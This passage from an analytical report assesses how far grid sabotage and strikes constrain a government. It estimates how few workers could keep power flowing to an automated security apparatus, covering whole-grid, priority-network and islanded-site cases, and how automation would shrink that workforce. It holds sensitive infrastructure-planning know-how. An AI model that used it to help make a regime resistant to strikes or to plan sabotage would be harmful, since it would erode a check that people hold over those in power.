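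The fall of Kai Wegner, Berlin's mayor, is the strongest evidence that sabotage can have political effects. According to OSW, he played tennis on the day of the January attack and made false claims about coordinating the relief effort. DW's *Berlin blackouts cast light on infrastructure in Germany* (2026) describes a man in an emergency shelter confronting him and asking, "What is going on in this city?" In July Wegner gave up the lead candidacy for the September election (Rhein-Zeitung's *Konsequenz nach Stromausfall* (2026)) but planned to stay in office until then (n-tv's *Das war Mist* (2026)). In the election, the governing coalition lost its majority and the Left party came first, according to n-tv's *Linke Spitzenkandidatin Eralp gewinnt Berliner Wahl deutlich vor der CDU* (2026).

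Crediting the saboteurs with that result would be a stretch. Voters had many other things to judge, and a mayor who had gone straight to the affected district and told the truth might have emerged stronger. Franziska Giffey, the city's economy minister, gained a reputation for competence from the same blackout. Die Linke is also a legal party that won votes, and its victory didn't meet the group's demands. The blackout did political damage through press scrutiny and an election, which an authoritarian ruler has less reason to fear.

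Such a ruler would also have less to fear from the outage itself, since bases and data centers with their own generators could keep running. Berlin's outage disabled some phone sites, and a similar one might disable street cameras and phone towers, but only in one area, and the government could send drones from elsewhere. To cut power to the whole security force, saboteurs would have to do far more damage than attackers did in any of these cases, and keep doing it faster than crews could repair it.

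The three attacks that caused outages cut off about 140,000 customers between them, while Nigeria's transmission workers blacked out a whole country.

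## An estimate of the staff needed to power an automated security apparatus

A government that let most of the country lose power could probably keep 1 GW of security equipment running for a month with 280 to 1,300 people. Keeping the whole grid of a mid-sized country running would take 2,300 to 5,700. These are this report's own estimates, and nobody seems to have published comparable figures. The ranges are wide because many of the inputs are guesses, but readers can substitute their own and recalculate.

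### Crews that lived at work in 2020

The best evidence on how few people can run a control room comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when some American grid companies moved their operators on site to keep them from catching the virus. *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026), by NYISO, which runs New York State's high-voltage grid, describes 37 volunteers who moved in on 23 March 2020 and stayed for eight weeks. They were 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers. The day shift worked from one control center and the night shift from another.

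Seven of them were on duty at any one time, according to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*. If all seven were operators, NYISO had 4.4 operators for each post, slightly below the usual five. Two 12-hour shifts need only 14 people a day, so the other 17 could rest or replace anyone who fell ill.

Those seven people relied on operators at other companies, who do most of the switching under NYISO's direction. Power Magazine's *Power Industry Pleads for Priority COVID-19 Testing, PPE for Mission-Essential Workers* reports that the state-owned New York Power Authority housed 85 workers and the utility National Grid 200. Adding NYISO's 37 gives 322. Some of these people ran power plants or worked in Massachusetts, and the count leaves out several New York utilities, but a few hundred is a much better estimate than 37.

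Running a smaller grid doesn't take many fewer people. The city utility in Tallahassee, Florida, rotated 44 workers through on-site housing, according to Electricity Forum, which is more than the grid operator NYISO housed for all of New York State.

The ESCC is a council of utility executives that works with the US government. Its guidance, *Assessing and Mitigating the Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2021), gives six weeks as the longest practical stay, because housing is expensive and each change of crew risks infection. NYISO's staff stayed two weeks longer, and NYPA (2020) announced in December that its transmission operators were moving back in. But most of these workers were volunteers with union agreements and overtime pay, and NYISO's staff could talk to their families through the gate on Thursdays. A crew that a ruler kept under guard might work less willingly. Housing willing operators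 on site would, however, prevent pickets from locking them out, as happened in Nigeria in 2022.

Companies would try hard to avoid using unqualified people. PJM's *Best practices for control centers to limit the spread of the coronavirus* allows for a "dirty" control room, where dispatchers who have tested positive but have no symptoms keep working. PJM meant this only for centers that could not otherwise fill their minimum posts.

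### Minimum crews at power plants

ESCC advised power plants to plan for losing 40% of their staff for nine months with no outside help. The essential people at a coal or gas plant are the control-room operators, their supervisors, the technicians who work outside the control room and those who maintain the instruments. Mechanics, chemists and ash-handling contractors are the next most important. EPRI describes plants that kept their operators and a skeleton maintenance crew on site and left everyone else at home on call.

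A crew can be so small that one illness shuts down a generating unit. In one of the council's examples, an operator tested positive, and the company sent home the other two crew members and then shut the unit down for cleaning. Staff could monitor the idle unit from an engineering workstation, but they couldn't have run it safely from there.

According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, American law requires at least two senior operators and two other operators on every shift at a plant with one running reactor, and five people in total for two running reactors that share a control room. The minimum includes one more person than the work requires, in case someone becomes unavailable. It doesn't cover the guards, radiation technicians and fire brigade that a reactor also needs. Newer regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, let developers of new reactors propose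 their own crew sizes, which could reduce the staff needed at a base that runs on microreactors.

The NRC's emergency limits on working hours in 2020 give a reasonable minimum for a month. They allowed 12-hour shifts with at least six days off in every 30:

people per post = hours in 30 days ÷ hours each person can work = 720 ÷ (24 × 12) = 2.5

That leaves nobody in reserve, so the estimate uses 2.5 people per post as its low figure and NYISO's 4.4 as its high one.

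### The load and the country

| Part of the security load | Assumption | MW |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 7 at 100 MW | 700 |
| Bases | 20 at 10 MW | 200 |
| Phone towers and camera hubs | 45,000 at 2 kilowatts | 90 |
| Charging | About 60,000 ground robots, at the bases | 10 |

The country has 50 GW of power plants, about one twenty-sixth of the American total. If it staffs them as the United States does, it has about 330 system operators filling 66 posts, 1,350 plant operators filling 270 posts, and 5,700 line and substation workers. A poorer country would probably have more people in each group.

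These are the other assumptions for a month:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Plant maintenance staff, compared with operators | 25% | 50% |
| Line and substation crews for the whole grid, compared with normal | 20% | 50% |
| People moving fuel, per GW of output from coal or gas | 10 | 50 |
| Control-room posts on the priority network | 10 | 20 |
| Operators on shift at each 500 MW unit | 4 | 8 |
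| Line and substation workers on the priority network | 120 | 680 |
| Operators on shift at each islanded data center | 2 | 6 |
| Operators on shift at each islanded base | 1 | 2 |
| Electricians at each islanded site | 1 | 4 |

The fuel figures are the weakest. They cover train crews, pipeline staff and people who unload coal, but not miners or gas field workers, because most coal plants have at least a month's supply in the yard. Gas plants don't have that reserve, so this reason doesn't justify leaving out gas field workers.

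### Three ways to get through a month

In the whole-grid case, the government keeps everyone supplied, which requires staffing all 66 control-room posts and all 270 plant posts. It stops construction and puts off routine maintenance. The estimate assumes that coal and gas plants generate 15 GW on average.

In a priority network, the government runs only the plants and lines it needs and cuts power to most other users. The estimate assumes 3 GW of demand because a 1 GW grid would probably be too fragile and the security sites share lines with other customers. The security load is 1 GW, hospitals, water and gas pumps use another 1 GW, and ordinary customers on the same lines use the remaining 1 GW. Eight 500 MW generating units meet this demand by producing 375 MW each. If one fails, the other seven have 875 MW of spare capacity, enough to replace its output if they respond in time.

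The low estimate is 20 line crews of five, plus 20 substation technicians. They could repair the lines to the large sites, but not those on the streets where the cameras are. The high estimate is 120 crews, or 600 people at the same crew size. Power Magazine mentions a team of six that made up 15% of a utility's workforce in its area, which implies a workforce of about 40, so 120 crews would cover roughly 15 such areas.

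**Islanded sites.** Each data center and base runs on its own plant. If each of the 45,000 towers and hubs has a small diesel generator with a two-week tank, and a driver can refill ten a day, refueling them takes 320 drivers on the road every day, or 400 with days off. The high figure includes these drivers, along with 150 tanker drivers and depot staff to supply the large sites with diesel. The low figure assumes that the large sites use pipeline gas and the towers and hubs have no power, so it covers only 910 MW.

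| Staff for one month | Whole grid | Priority network | Islanded sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room staff | 165–290 | 25–90 | 0–10 |
| Plant technicians | 840–1,800 | 100–420 | 110–540 |
| Line and substation crews | 1,140–2,850 | 120–680 | 30–110 |
| Fuel transport | 150–750 | 30–150 | 10–550 |
| Total | 2,300–5,700 | 280–1,300 | 150–1,200 |

The largest reduction in staff comes from cutting off other electricity users. Islanding then reduces staff surprisingly little, because each of the 27 separate power plants needs someone on shift, and the last 9% of the load needs more drivers than all the large sites combined.

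The priority network is also the hardest for strikers to stop, because it needs only 80 to 280 of the country's 1,350 plant operators and 25 to 90 of its 330 system operators. A strike would have to keep out roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of both groups, though fewer could be enough if the people who stayed at work were at plants the network doesn't need. ESCC suggests moving operators from idle units to more important ones, but it warns that every plant requires site-specific training.

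### How soon a walkout would bite

The times below assume that the people in the table above walk out too, and that nobody switches anything off on the way.

| Case | First failures | When security sites lose power | Most likely replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | Within hours | When their backup fuel runs out, often after 1–3 days at data centers and up to 14 days at a well-stocked base | Managers, trainers and retirees |
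| Priority network | Hours to a few days | The same | Operators from idle plants, managers |
| Islanded sites | A day to a week, one site at a time | At once, unless the site has a second supply | Military mechanics, crews from other sites |

An islanded site already runs on its own generators, so it has no backup when the crew leaves unless it has a second supply. But a walkout at one base wouldn't affect the other 26 sites, and the government would need to replace only five or ten workers.

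Utilities have given some thought to replacing strikers. ESCC tells power plants to consult their existing plans for work stoppages and to keep lists of retirees and former operators. For control rooms, it also suggests trainers, engineers and people from neighboring companies that use the same software. NERC (2020) told federal regulators that more than half of the companies it had questioned would support requests for mutual aid, though they were offering to help colleagues who were ill, not to break a strike.

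The council wants these people only to monitor the system while certified operators do the switching, except in extreme circumstances. Each control room has its own customized software, vocabulary and critical customers to learn. NYISO's operations manager said in Greentech Media's *New York's Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live* that the software alone takes months to learn, and that many recruits had run submarine reactors or worked in air traffic control. With six months' warning, a government could train some of its own military staff.

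As in Northern Ireland in 1974, soldiers could soon replace the fuel drivers but would need engineers to direct them in the plants. The government would still need to find several hundred qualified operators to run the whole grid, but it might find enough for the priority network among managers and recent retirees if they were willing.

### Running for years

A month of 12-hour shifts wears people out, and a grid that skips maintenance gradually loses its spare equipment. In 2020 NERC found no specific threat to reliability in the first weeks of the pandemic, but it reported that companies were already worried about delayed maintenance and construction.

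The estimate for a period of years returns to five people per post. It raises plant maintenance staff to 50% to 100% of the number of operators and doubles the line, substation and fuel crews.

| Case | One month | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 2,300–5,700 | 4,900–10,200 |
| Priority network | 280–1,300 | 600–2,400 |
| Islanded sites | 150–1,200 | 330–2,100 |

The second column leaves out the people who produce the fuel, a serious omission over a period of years. If the priority network burned only coal, 3 GW would take about 10 million tonnes a year. At the world average of roughly 1,500 tonnes per worker, supplying that coal would take about 7,000 people, several times as many as run the network. A large mechanized mine might produce that much with 1,000. A government could import the coal instead, but it would then depend on ports and foreign suppliers rather than miners.

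A priority network with 1,500 people would also need 120 recruits a year if 8% of its staff left annually, as in the United States. Training that many would take only a small program, and a government that started early could choose every recruit for loyalty. After five years, 600 of the 1,500 might be people it had picked. Running the network for years takes about twice as many people as running it for a month, but it also gives the government time to become less vulnerable to a strike.

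### What automation would change

The middle of the range for running the priority network for years is about 1,500 people: 75 in grid control rooms, 440 at plants, 800 on lines and substations, and 180 moving fuel. The calculations below assume that inspection is 30% of the line and substation work and repair is the rest, and that half of the 240 plant operators work in control rooms. They also assume that each kind of automation does 80% of the work it takes over and needs one technician for every ten people it replaces. With no spare parts, repair and maintenance take twice as many people.

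| Change | People needed | Difference | Next bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | | Grid and plant operators |
| Automated inspection | 1,320 | −12% | Grid and plant operators |
| Automated control rooms | 1,350 | −9% | Technicians outside the control room |
| Automated repair and plant maintenance | 950 | −37% | Grid and plant operators |
| All three | 640 | −58% | Plant technicians, robot technicians |
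| A long period without spare parts | 2,250 | +51% | Specialist mechanics and parts makers |

Automating repair would reduce the staff needed by about 550, far more than any other kind of automation, but it is also the kind furthest from being achieved. It would do little to protect a government in the first days of a strike, because a grid can run longer without line crews than without any other workers. Automating the control rooms would replace only 140 people, but they include most of the workers whose absence causes trouble within hours. A government that feared a strike would therefore automate the control rooms first, even though repair robots would reduce its wage bill more.

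With all three, about 15 people would remain in the grid control rooms, few enough for a government to house and guard. Soldiers could do much of the work of the 180 fuel workers. The plants would still need about 180 technicians, and nearly 100 more people would look after the robots and software. This last group could become the new bottleneck, since a strike by them would eventually stop repairs everywhere the robots had replaced crews.

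A parts shortage would increase the number of staff needed. Crews can rebuild a pump or strip a working unit for parts to keep another running, so the estimate doubles the number of crews. Robots need parts too, so a blockaded government might have to go back to human crews just when it had lost most of them. If it also couldn't get new turbine blades or large transformers, it couldn't keep every plant running, however many loyal mechanics it had, and would have to reduce the load.
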